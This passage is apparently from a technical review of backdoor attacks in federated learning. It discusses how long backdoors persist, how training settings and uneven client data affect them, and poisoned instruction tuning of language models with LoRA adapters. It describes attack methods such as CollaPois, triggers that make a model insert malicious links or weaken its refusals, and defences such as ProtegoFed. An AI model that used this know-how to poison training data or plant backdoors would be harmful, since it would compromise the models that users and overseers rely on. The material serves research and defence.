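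On MNIST and the loan records, spacing the updates out improved the attack up to an intermediate interval. With longer waits, the model could forget the first pieces before the last arrived. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, intervals from 1 to 50 rounds gave similar results. Although the malicious-client fraction and local poisoning rate were the same at every interval, the outcome ranged from a ruined model to a working backdoor.

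Lachnit and Karame also found that several full replacements in one round often made training diverge. They studied FCBA, which extends the split-trigger attack by also training on combinations of the trigger's pieces, and divided the enlargement factor by the number of malicious clients in the round. Even then, when malicious clients used small batches and so took many steps per round, clean accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the ASR fell to nearly zero. Past a certain point, more aggressive training therefore lowers clean accuracy without strengthening the backdoor.

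### Recovery and forgetting

After an attack, honest clients keep training, and they tend to repair the main task faster than they remove the backdoor. Damage to the main task produces large errors on their data, and their gradients point towards fixing them. A backdoor produces almost no errors on data without the trigger, so it usually fades only as honest updates happen to change the weights it depends on. Xie and colleagues generally expected clean accuracy to drop slightly right after an attack and return to normal within a few rounds.

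How fast a backdoor fades depends partly on how closely its trigger resembles ordinary data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars. They suspect that green cars are closer to other participants' images, so training on those images overwrites the backdoor. Xie and colleagues found a similar difference on the loan records. After 20 rounds, the ASR was 85.72% for a trigger built from features that mattered little to the main task, and 0% for one built from important features.

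Backdoor accuracy doesn't always fall steadily. On CIFAR-10, it dropped soon after a model replacement and later rose again without another attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which lets the attacker find a backdoored model very close to the old global model. Most of the models around it lack the backdoor, so honest clients' larger steps first move the global model away from it. Later training often leads back to a backdoored model because the attack has shifted the global model in that direction.

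The next-word predictor showed no such drop. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of its weights, and participants updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. So if a trigger sentence contained rare words, honest participants rarely changed the weights behind the backdoor.

Splitting the trigger also seemed to help on MNIST. Fifty rounds after the attack, the ASR was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the whole one. But Xie and colleagues inserted the split trigger through four enlarged updates, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the whole trigger through a single one in round 18. They kept the total number of trigger pixels almost equal, but the three extra updates, each of which nearly replaced the model, could account for some of the difference.

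### Early and late attacks

Early in training, honest updates are large and share a direction because every client is still learning the same basic patterns. They therefore don't cancel out in the replacement formula, and they keep changing the model substantially in later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted a word-prediction backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last.

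Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, tested this on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of them per round. One malicious client poisoned 40 of every 128 samples and multiplied its update by ten in round 11, 16 or 21. The model began to converge around round 20. They also tested a trigger split into four pieces, with the last piece arriving in the listed round. The table gives the average ASR over the ten rounds after insertion, for two of their four data settings:

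| How classes were spread over clients | Trigger | Round 11 | Round 16 | Round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | Whole | 95.8% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Moderately uneven | Split | 23.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| Very uneven | Whole | 52.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Very uneven | Split | 77.8% | 67.8% | 11.8% |

Later insertion helped the whole-trigger attack only when the data was very uneven, and the evidence for this is weak because the spread of results at rounds 16 and 21 was more than 20 points. With moderately uneven data, the whole trigger already had an ASR above 95% at round 11, which left little room for improvement. The split trigger did worse with later insertion in both settings, contrary to the general claim that late attacks are stronger.

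In another test, Liu, Hu and Shu had 20% of clients first train on data that resembled the whole population's, which made the global model converge faster. This raised the ASR for an attack in round 11 from 52.9% to 80.6% on very uneven data, but made no difference on moderately uneven data. The increase fits the idea that large honest updates dilute early backdoors, although the results on very uneven data again varied widely.

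Early attacks also disturbed the main task more. Clean accuracy usually fell suddenly and then recovered, and the drop was larger when the data was more uneven. The split trigger caused the deepest drop and the slowest recovery, which Liu, Hu and Shu attribute to its use of several enlarged updates in a row. An attack near convergence hardly affected clean accuracy. A curve measured right after an early attack can therefore show a steep trade-off that mostly disappears within a few rounds.

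### Scores during and after an attack

Lachnit and Karame averaged both scores separately for the rounds during the attack and the rounds after it. The results below cover three attacks with their originally published training settings and no defence. In the DarkFed attack, malicious clients have no real data for the task and train on synthetic data instead.

| Attack | Clean accuracy: during → after | Backdoor accuracy: during → after | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
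|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 88.9% → 90.5% | 72.3% → 40.1% | 312 |
| DarkFed | 84.2% → 85.1% | 22.4% → 9.9% | 0 |
| FCBA | 63.3% → 83.5% | 52.6% → 35.8% | 237 |

FCBA, the only one of the three attacks that enlarges its updates, appears to be very damaging during the attack, but clean accuracy was 20 points higher afterwards. Reporting only the later figure would hide most of this loss, while reporting only the earlier one would make a temporary loss look permanent. For Chameleon, the time of measurement hardly changes clean accuracy but greatly changes how strong the backdoor appears.

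A3FL was much more durable. Its backdoor accuracy averaged 95.6% during the attack and 74.5% afterwards, and stayed above 50% for 1,000 rounds. However, in the 2026 version of BackFed, Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated those attacks' results. The 2025 version gives A3FL as an example. A3FL's code allowed poisoned images to contain impossible pixel values, and the attack became significantly weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this.

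Counting rounds above a threshold can also be misleading. One attack in BackFed uses rare but natural images instead of an added pattern. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 46.6% ASR at the end of the attack and peaked at 50.5%. Its recorded lifespan was zero rounds because its ASR was not above 50% once the attack stopped. With a 40% threshold, the same backdoor might have had a long lifespan.

### How honest clients shorten a backdoor's life

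For attacks with ordinary-sized updates, honest clients' training settings can matter as much as the attacker's. Lachnit and Karame tested a baseline attack that only poisons and relabels data, along with more elaborate attacks. They used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and ten clients per round. The attack started at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training.

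Each experiment changed one setting for the honest clients and tried several values of the same setting for the malicious clients. The table shows how much each change lowered the best result the attacker could get. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

| Change in honest clients' settings | Backdoor accuracy during the attack | Backdoor accuracy afterwards | Rounds above 50% afterwards |
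|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 → 0.5 | −13.15 points | −6.26 points | −79.8% |
| Momentum, 0.8 → 0.99 | −22.68 points | −0.79 points | −62.75% |
| Passes over the data, 2 → 20 | −70.69 points | −1.66 points | −100% |
| Batch size, 128 → 32 | −36.15 points | −10.79 points | −97.05% |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 → 0.001 | −10.40 points | −1.59 points | −70% |

All of these changes make honest clients take more steps, take larger steps or keep their weights smaller. More passes over the data had the greatest effect during the attack. They lowered backdoor accuracy afterwards by less than two points, but in the learning-rate runs there was little left to remove, because average backdoor accuracy after the attack never exceeded 18% and a model without a backdoor would score about 10%. The number of rounds with backdoor accuracy above 50% is therefore a better measure of forgetting here.

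The learning rates in the table are starting values. Honest clients reduced theirs by 0.1% per round, so a rate of 0.5 had fallen to about 0.18 when the attack began. With a constant learning rate, the four more elaborate attacks followed the same pattern, but clean accuracy fell further.

Several of the changes had little effect on clean accuracy, which varied by at most 0.72 points across the tested batch sizes and numbers of passes, and by at most 2.03 points when weight decay changed. Higher momentum lowered it by up to 10.84 points. A learning rate of 0.2 already weakened the backdoor considerably, with about the same clean accuracy as 0.05. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet task, however, raising the learning rate to 0.5 during an FCBA attack lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

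Lachnit and Karame also fitted regressions to their results. The learning rate and the number of passes had significant effects both during and after the attack, while batch size and weight decay had significant effects only afterwards. A setting can therefore make a backdoor fade sooner without making it much harder to insert. The regressions explained less than a fifth of the variation, so they are a poor guide to the effect of any one combination of settings.

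Larger models also seemed to forget more slowly. When honest clients used a low learning rate, FCBA's backdoor lasted much longer in VGG17, which has about 74 times as many weights as the ResNet20 used in the main experiments. Lachnit and Karame think the larger network has enough capacity to keep both tasks. When honest clients used a learning rate of 0.5, the backdoor's success rate fell below 50% as soon as the attack ended, whatever the attacker's learning rate.

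Lachnit and Karame varied training settings but not the local poisoning rate, so their results don't show whether an attacker could poison more samples to make up for stronger training by honest clients. Testing that would require varying the local poisoning rate at several learning rates for the honest clients.

### The server's step size

The server learning rate sets how far the global model moves towards the clients' average in each round. Dao and colleagues found that larger steps made a fixed-pattern backdoor grow faster during the attack but also fade faster once the attack stopped. With a server learning rate of 0.1, the backdoor grew slowly but lasted longer.

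The one-dimensional model from the discussion of averaging gives the same pattern. If $\rho$ is the server learning rate, the backdoor's position changes by

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \rho\left[\alpha a(1-s_t) - (1-\alpha)h s_t\right]$$

The server learning rate multiplies the attackers' push and the honest clients' correction equally. It changes how fast the model reaches its final position but not where that position is. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$ and $h = 0.05$, which give a final position of 0.53:

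| Server learning rate | Position after 30 rounds of attack | Position after 300 rounds of attack | Rounds to lose half the backdoor after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 138 |

The poisoned data is the same in every row. An experimenter who stopped after 30 rounds would conclude that small server steps protect the model. After 300 rounds they would find almost no difference, and small steps would look harmful if they kept measuring after the attack.

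In the 2025 version of BackFed, Dao and colleagues recommended a server learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6 to balance resisting the attack against recovering from it. They based this on a single type of attack, and the best value probably depends on how long attackers remain active. A lower rate helps most against a brief attack that uses ordinary-sized updates, while a higher rate is better for recovering from a backdoor that has had time to grow.

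## Unequal client data and personalised models

Honest clients' updates counteract a backdoor more or less strongly depending on the data those clients hold. In real federations the datasets differ, so one phone may hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly photographs of food. Researchers call such data non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). With non-IID data, few clients may hold a given kind of input, and honest updates vary more in direction. Honest updates can therefore strongly correct a backdoor in one federation and barely correct it in another, even at the same poisoning rate.

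### Dirichlet partitioning

Most experimenters create non-IID data by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly. A common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 100%. Its concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the mixes are. With only two classes, cats and dogs, the distribution gives:

| $\alpha$ for each class | Clients with over 90% of their images in one class |
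|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | Almost none |

At $\alpha = 1$, every split from all cats to all dogs is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as it grows, all clients approach the same mix.

*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) used this method to divide CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. FedAvg became less accurate as $\alpha$ fell, even without an attack. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy dropped to around 35%, compared with 86% for centralised training. The accuracy lost to a backdoor therefore has to be measured against an unpoisoned model trained on the same uneven split.

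The same $\alpha$ can produce very different client data. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$ each class gets 0.05. Other papers give each class the full 0.5. The chance that two random images from one client share a class is 70% under the first convention and 25% under the second.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues instead divided the images of each class among the clients, which also makes the datasets unequal in size. For their 200 CIFAR-10 clients, this method implies that the standard deviation of dataset size is about 44% of the mean. A malicious client's weight in FedAvg would therefore depend partly on chance. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in earlier backdoor papers and list this variation among the obstacles to comparing those papers.

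### Correct labels on honest clients

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the backdoor inputs, such as images of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", only to the attacker. In one experiment, they gave the attacker 100%, 50% or 10% of these inputs and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and the sentiment of tweets, and predicting the next word in a text.

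On all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of the inputs, although it was still fairly strong at 50%. The honest clients' correct labels counteract the backdoor, as correctly labelled circles counteracted label flipping in the sketch experiment.

But Wang and colleagues divided a fixed set of inputs between the attacker and honest clients, so the attacker had fewer poisoned samples whenever honest clients had more correctly labelled ones. Some of the weakening may come from this reduction in poisoned samples. A cleaner test would keep the attacker's samples fixed and add correctly labelled copies to honest clients.

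A successful backdoor also tends to reduce main-task accuracy more when many honest clients hold the inputs it targets, because those inputs are likely to appear in the clean test set too.

When data is uneven across clients, honest clients can end up correcting a backdoor only in some rounds. Suppose 100 honest clients each hold images from one of ten classes, with ten clients per class, and the server picks ten clients at random each round. In about a third of rounds, no selected client would have any images of a given class. If every client held all ten classes, every selected client could help correct a backdoor that affected ordinary images of that class.

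### Conflicting results on uneven data

Honest updates that point in different directions could help an attacker, because they add up to a smaller total. Nine honest clients' updates, each one unit long, add up to nine units if they all point the same way, but only three if they are at right angles to one another. A malicious update of one unit is a ninth of the honest total in the first case and a third in the second.

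However, malicious clients that use only data poisoning also train on uneven data. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured the angles between updates on FEMNIST and found that updates from data poisoning scattered about as much as honest ones. Uneven data therefore weakens the malicious clients as well as the honest ones.

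In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) found that as client data became more uneven, the median attack success rate fell and the results varied more. They made the data more uneven by limiting how many classes each client held. Half the clients in each round were malicious and poisoned half of every batch. They ran each setting ten times with different class mixes on the malicious clients. They think that each client's model overfits to the few classes it sees, and that these strong features suppress the trigger.

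Zawad and colleagues used the split-trigger attack from Xie and colleagues, who had found that ASR stayed stable on three image datasets for $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 10. Different training settings may explain why the two results differ. Zawad and colleagues gave malicious and honest clients the same settings, whereas Xie and colleagues let malicious clients make more passes over their data. Xie and colleagues also included all four malicious clients in every round of ten clients, which gave them 40% of the weight regardless of how the data was distributed. Their stable result is good evidence about strong, coordinated attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks by a few clients with poisoned data.

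Results from other experiments are equally mixed. *HPE* (2026) reports stable backdoor performance at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$ in self-supervised learning, where clients train without labels. In the MNIST runs by Liu, Hu and Shu, an early attack was much weaker on very uneven data. *CACTUS* (2026) found that, in training without a central server, moving from evenly distributed data to $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 64.7% and the ASR from 51.2% to 11.3%. A model that learns its main task badly may also learn the backdoor badly.

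Which classes the malicious clients hold can matter more than how much they poison. When Zawad and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients and the total number of poisoned samples, they found no clear pattern in the ASR. The class mix was a better predictor. They measured its distance from the overall mix as

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where $O_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the malicious data and $E_i$ its frequency in all the training data. In one test they gave attackers a false picture of the overall mix, so that the attackers built their datasets to match the wrong one:

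| Distance between false and true mix | ASR on FEMNIST | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 18% |

The malicious clients in the sketch experiment changed between runs, which may therefore have affected its results considerably. Averaging over several random choices of malicious clients would reduce this problem.

### A coordinated attack on uneven data

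Lai and colleagues designed an attack called CollaPois to keep malicious updates aligned when clients' data differs. The attacker pools the compromised clients' data and trains one backdoored model on it. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, that client sends an update pointing from the current global model towards the backdoored one. This is model poisoning, so the relevant quantity is the fraction of malicious clients rather than the fraction of poisoned data.

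They also derived a lower bound on the fraction of clients the attacker needs, assuming that honest updates oppose the malicious ones. Let $\beta$ be the angle between an honest update and the exact opposite of the malicious direction, in radians. If $\beta$ is the same for all honest clients and all updates have the same length, their bound becomes

$$\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|N|} \ge \frac{2-\beta^2}{4-\beta^2}$$

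where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of compromised clients and $|N|$ the number of all clients. The derivation replaces $\cos\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$, which is inaccurate for large angles. Using the exact cosine gives higher requirements:

| Angle $\beta$ | Fraction needed, published bound | Fraction needed, exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 31% | 33% |
| 75° | 13% | 21% |
| 80° | 2% | 15% |

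Both columns support the claim that an attacker needs fewer clients when honest updates are more scattered. But the approximation makes very small fractions of clients look sufficient when the updates are not yet scattered enough. The condition guarantees only that the global model moves in the malicious direction in one round, not that the backdoor works. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that attacks by 1% of clients or fewer can work.

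Lai and colleagues tested the attack on tweets divided among 5,600 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,400 clients. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100, and the server selected 1% of clients per round. With 1% of clients compromised and no defence, the average ASR was 83.33% at $\alpha = 0.01$, 80.00% at $\alpha = 1$ and 79.89% at $\alpha = 100$. Clean accuracy did not drop noticeably. Uneven data helped the attack slightly, with average ASR 3.44 points higher at the lowest $\alpha$ than at the highest.

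CollaPois also worked on personalised models, which adapt to each client's data. On FEMNIST, simpler attacks did poorly against FedDC, a method that corrects for differences between local and global models, but CollaPois remained effective. With MetaFed, in which clients learn from neighbouring clients' models, CollaPois had a slightly higher ASR when data was spread more evenly across clients. Lai and colleagues suggest that neighbours with very different data have less knowledge to pass on, including the backdoor.

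One study reports that compromising 0.5% of clients was enough to backdoor 15% of honest clients with an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, even under robust training methods that limit or discard unusual updates. At the same fraction, the most affected quarter of honest clients had an average ASR of 86.12%. The average over all clients was lower, which could make the defences look more effective than they were for that quarter.

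### What a global average hides

Suppose an attack on ten clients with equal test sets produces an average ASR of 20% and lowers average clean accuracy by one point. At least three different outcomes fit these figures:

| Outcome | ASR on each client | Accuracy lost on each client |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 20% on all ten | 1 point on all ten |
| Severe for two clients | 100% on two, 0% on eight | 5 points on the same two, none on the rest |
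| Success and damage separated | 100% on two, 0% on eight | None on those two, 5 points on two others |

In the last case, the two clients with a working backdoor lose no accuracy, while two others lose accuracy without having a working backdoor. With plain FedAvg, all clients receive the same model, so such differences come from their test data. With personalisation, the models differ too.

Lai and colleagues grouped honest FEMNIST clients by how strongly the attack affected them. They also compared each group's labels with those in the attacker's pooled data, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same distribution:

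| Honest clients | Label similarity | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Rest of the top quarter | 0.91 | 67.11% |
| Second quarter | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Bottom half | 0.85 | 31.60% |

The overall ASR, weighted by group size, is about 47%, which is not representative of any group. Clients whose data resembled the attacker's were more vulnerable, probably because their updates pointed in a similar direction to the attacker's.

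However, the differences between groups may be exaggerated. Lai and colleagues ranked clients by the sum of their clean accuracy and ASR, so clients with high values for both, and therefore a weak trade-off, tend to rank highest. The average FEMNIST client had about 36 test images, which gives a measured ASR of 70% a standard error of nearly 8 points, so some clients would rank highly by chance.

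Their ASR formula also includes test samples that already belong to the target class. A client that holds mostly that class therefore gets a high ASR even without a backdoor, and such clients are common when $\alpha$ is small. On the tweets, which have two labels, an accurate unpoisoned model would have an ASR of about 50% if the labels were equally common.

Averages can also hide the harm a defence does to some clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tested its defence at $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Main-task accuracy stayed above 95%, but the defence wrongly flagged 24% to 29% of honest updates overall and 82% to 93% of those from the five worst-affected clients. Wang and colleagues measure inequality between clients by dividing the lowest client accuracy by the highest, so a value of 1 means the model is equally accurate for every client.

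### Sharing all or part of the model

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested whether personalisation itself stops backdoors. One client with a local poisoning rate of 50% took part in every tenth round. On CIFAR-10, its poisoned images made up 0.55% of the pooled data, but a trigger that blended a faint picture into the images reached an ASR of 97.5% with FedAvg and a ResNet-18. They measured ASR only on the other clients' test data. The attack barely changed clean accuracy.

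Most methods that shared the whole model gave no protection against backdoors. Fine-tuning the finished global model on each client's data left the ASR unchanged even after 50 passes. One apparent exception, pFedMe, became more vulnerable when clients trained for longer in each round.

Methods that kept part of the model private resisted backdoors much better. In FedRep, clients share the layers that extract features from an image, but each trains its own final classifier. This kept the ASR of the blended trigger below 20% and that of the other triggers below 10%. The shared layers still learned to detect the trigger, since triggered images formed a separate cluster in their output. But honest clients never trained their classifiers to assign that cluster to the target class.

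In FedBN, clients do not share the layers that rescale signals inside the network. This protected a ResNet-18 from backdoors when clients had uneven data but not when their data was evenly distributed, probably because the clients' private layers then became too similar. Uneven data can therefore help contain a backdoor.

Qin and colleagues also tried resetting the final classifier of a finished FedAvg model and retraining it on each client's own data. The blended trigger gave these results:

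| Network | ASR: before → after | Clean accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 47.2% | 78.1% → 81.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 76.7% → 13.8% | 74.5% → 76.1% |

Both scores improved, so removing part of this backdoor did not reduce accuracy. Retraining the classifier without resetting it barely changed the ASR, which suggests that little in ordinary local training acted to undo the link between trigger and target.

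Private classifiers don't always protect honest clients from backdoors. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested FedRep with one poisoned client and three honest ones. The honest clients' ASR averaged 63.3%, compared with 94.9% under FedAvg, but the paper attributes this gap to early stopping rather than protection. The backdoor worked about as well on honest clients as on the poisoned one.

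A likely reason for the different results is where the shared layers place triggered inputs. If these inputs form their own cluster, a classifier trained only on clean data has not learned to assign them to the target class. If the trigger makes them resemble ordinary examples of the target class, the same classifier will assign them to it, as the attacker intends. *DCInject* (2026) notes that backdoors can survive personalisation by exploiting natural class features in this way. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) and *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) also report successful attacks on partly shared models, so the low ASRs that Qin and colleagues measured apply to the simple triggers they tested.

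## Fine-tuning language models, and whether share or number matters

Poisoned data can also reach honest clients. This is a particular concern when several organisations fine-tune a large language model together, because much of their training text comes from outside sources. Nobody enlarges an update or times an attack in this setting, so it is a good setting for studying how the amount of poison and its spread across clients affect a backdoor.

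### Small adapters and outside data

In federated instruction tuning, clients start from an existing language model and train it on instructions paired with good answers. Retraining and sending billions of weights in every round would be expensive, so clients usually train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). The original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses

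$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ has only $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-4 adapter has 32,768. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Training then follows FedAvg, except that the clients and the server exchange only $A$ and $B$.

Zhao and colleagues list several ways poisoned text can get into honest clients' data. Clients may train on unverified public collections of chatbot conversations, on crowd-sourced examples, or on text from their own users. An attacker only has to contribute to one of these sources. The server and all clients then follow the protocol, but the clients with poisoned data unknowingly teach the model a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues call these clients "affected".

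### Spreading the poison over more clients

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models with seven billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on two sets of factual questions. They divided the data evenly among ten clients and trained rank-4 adapters for 100 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round. The backdoor made the model add to its answer a sentence containing a malicious link. The trigger was either a set of rare letter combinations or the ordinary word "Firstly".

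With 10% of every client's data poisoned, the ASR was between 92.79% and 99.51% for all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The ordinary word "Firstly" worked about as well as the rare letters. Factual questions seldom begin with that word, so the clean data probably contained few examples that contradicted the backdoor.

In the sweep described earlier, they varied the local poisoning rate on all ten clients. In a second one, they kept the rate at 10% and varied the number of affected clients, and main-task accuracy stayed relatively stable. Converting both sweeps to pooled shares makes them comparable:

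| Affected clients | Local poisoning rate | Pooled poisoned share | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

Spreading poison over all ten clients worked at least about as well as putting twice as much on four of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that the lowest local rate that gave an ASR of 60% fell as more clients were affected. This would be expected even if only the pooled share mattered, but the table implies that the pooled share needed for 60% also fell, from at most 4% with four affected clients to at most 2% with ten.

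Two effects described earlier would explain this. Within a round, adding more poison to the same client has less and less effect, and the six clean clients may weaken the backdoor.

Adapters may add a third effect, because the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately and the model then multiplies the averages. In an invented example, each part of the adapter is a single number, starting at $A=1$ and $B=0$. One of ten clients returns $A=3$ and $B=2$, which changes the product from 0 to 6, and the other nine return the adapter unchanged. The averages are 1.2 and 0.2, so the global product changes by 0.24, less than half of the 0.6 that averaging the clients' products would give. If all ten clients return $A=3$ and $B=2$, the global change is 6. Real adapters change much less in a round, so this extra dilution is probably small.

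### The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio

To follow the backdoor during training, Zhao and colleagues split each round's global update into a part that serves the backdoor and a part that doesn't. They estimated the backdoor direction by comparing the average update of affected clients with that of clean clients:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

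The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) is the squared length of the global update along this direction, divided by the squared length of the rest:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta_{\text{global}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}} - \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta_{\text{global}}) \rVert^2}$$

If the update is 3 units long along $\hat v$ and 4 units long at right angles to it, the BSNR is 9/16, or about 0.56. Computing it requires knowing which clients are affected, so experimenters can use it, but a server can't use it to find poisoned clients.

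During training, the BSNR rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. At first the model doesn't produce the backdoor output on triggered inputs, so affected clients' updates push strongly towards the backdoor. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest. Once the model has learned it, the loss on triggered samples is close to zero, so those samples hardly affect the updates, and affected and clean clients send similar ones. A low BSNR late in training can therefore mean the model has already learned the backdoor.

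The BSNR peaked earlier when more clients were affected. The height of the peak rose until half the clients were affected, then fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement. When few clean clients remain, their average is a noisy estimate of an unpoisoned update, which makes the estimated backdoor direction unreliable. The backdoor itself doesn't weaken, and the ASR is high when all ten clients are affected. The BSNR can't be computed in that case because there are no clean clients to compare with.

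A calculation supports this explanation but also complicates it. If all updates are equally noisy, the variance of the difference between two group averages is proportional to $1/a + 1/c$, for $a$ affected and $c$ clean clients. This sum is 0.4 for five affected and five clean clients, and 1.11 for nine affected and one clean. It is also 1.11 for one affected and nine clean, so better measurement may also account for some of the rise at shares below one half.

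### Other triggers and uneven poisoning

*ProtegoFed*, by some of the same researchers, repeats both sweeps. The backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's data was poisoned and became pronounced at about 10%. The main experiments divided the data evenly among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of it. Three of the four question-answering datasets had only 5,000 training examples each, so each client had 200, 20 of them poisoned.

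The paper tests four kinds of trigger: rare letter combinations, a fixed sentence, words placed in two parts of the prompt at once, and text rewritten in the style of the Bible. It also reports accuracy after training on completely clean data, which makes it possible to estimate what the backdoors cost, assuming that those runs used the same model:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, four triggers | ASR, four triggers |
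|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 45.86% | 41.63% to 46.36% | 21.46% to 98.08% |
| FreebaseQA | 64.95% | 61.45% to 65.30% | 47.95% to 99.90% |
| CoQA | 73.09% | 71.49% to 74.50% | 96.79% to 99.80% |
| NQ | 74.80% | 73.85% to 75.70% | 99.20% to 99.55% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points over the 16 combinations. Stronger backdoors didn't consistently cause larger drops. On FreebaseQA, the Bible-style trigger had an ASR of 99.90% and slightly higher accuracy than the clean run, while the two-part trigger had an ASR of only 47.95% and the largest drop, 3.50 points. With 2,000 test questions, a single accuracy score near 65% has a standard error of about one point, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

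The defence in *ProtegoFed*, which has the same name, removes suspicious samples before training starts. Each client computes each sample's gradient in one part of the adapter, converts these gradients into frequencies, and groups similar ones. It sends the server only the centre of its largest group. The server combines these centres into a global one, and each client keeps only the samples in the same group as the global centre. This also helps clients whose largest group is the poisoned one. The filter found between 92% and 100% of poisoned samples in the main experiments and reduced the ASR to zero. When no samples were poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

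Comparing models trained with and without the filter gives another estimate of how much the backdoor lowers clean accuracy. For eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, filtering changed clean accuracy by between −0.35 and +2.60 points. For Llama-2-70B, it raised clean accuracy from 73.50% to 82.90%. A nine-point loss from the backdoor would be a clear exception to the pattern, but one result on one dataset is weak evidence that very large models lose more accuracy. Without the filter, the attack success rate was 97.90% for this model and 98.35% for one with 3 billion weights.

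Honest clients are unlikely to collect equal amounts of poison, so the paper also tests three uneven settings. In the first, each client's local rate is drawn at random between 0% and 40%. In the second, the rates come from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$ and can't exceed 50%. The third removes this limit, so poisoned samples can outnumber clean ones on some clients. The filter kept the ASR at or near zero in all three. These settings don't isolate the effect of uneven spread, because the total amount of poison also changes. The first, for example, has an average local rate of 20%, twice that of the main experiments.

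### Damage that clean accuracy misses

A fine-tuned model can keep answering ordinary questions well while its behaviour on other untriggered inputs gets worse. *FedGraph* reports how often attacks succeeded both with and without the trigger. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat with FedAvg and one of the attacks, which inserts a fixed trigger:

| What the attacker wants | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
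|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 0% | 70.71% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0% | 50% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 44% | 48% |

The first two rows are backdoors in the usual sense. In the third row, the trigger made almost no difference. With the paper's defence switched on, both figures in that row fell to 1%, so the poisoned data had probably weakened the model's refusals in general. The attacker's goal conflicted directly with the model's intended behaviour here, but a test set of ordinary questions wouldn't show this conflict.

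### Adapter rank

Even a small adapter can hold a backdoor. The federated results above used rank 4 and still reached an ASR close to 100%. The clearest evidence that rank matters comes from centralised training.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. The training set had 546 clean examples, to which Lelle added 25 poisoned ones:

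| Adapter rank | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
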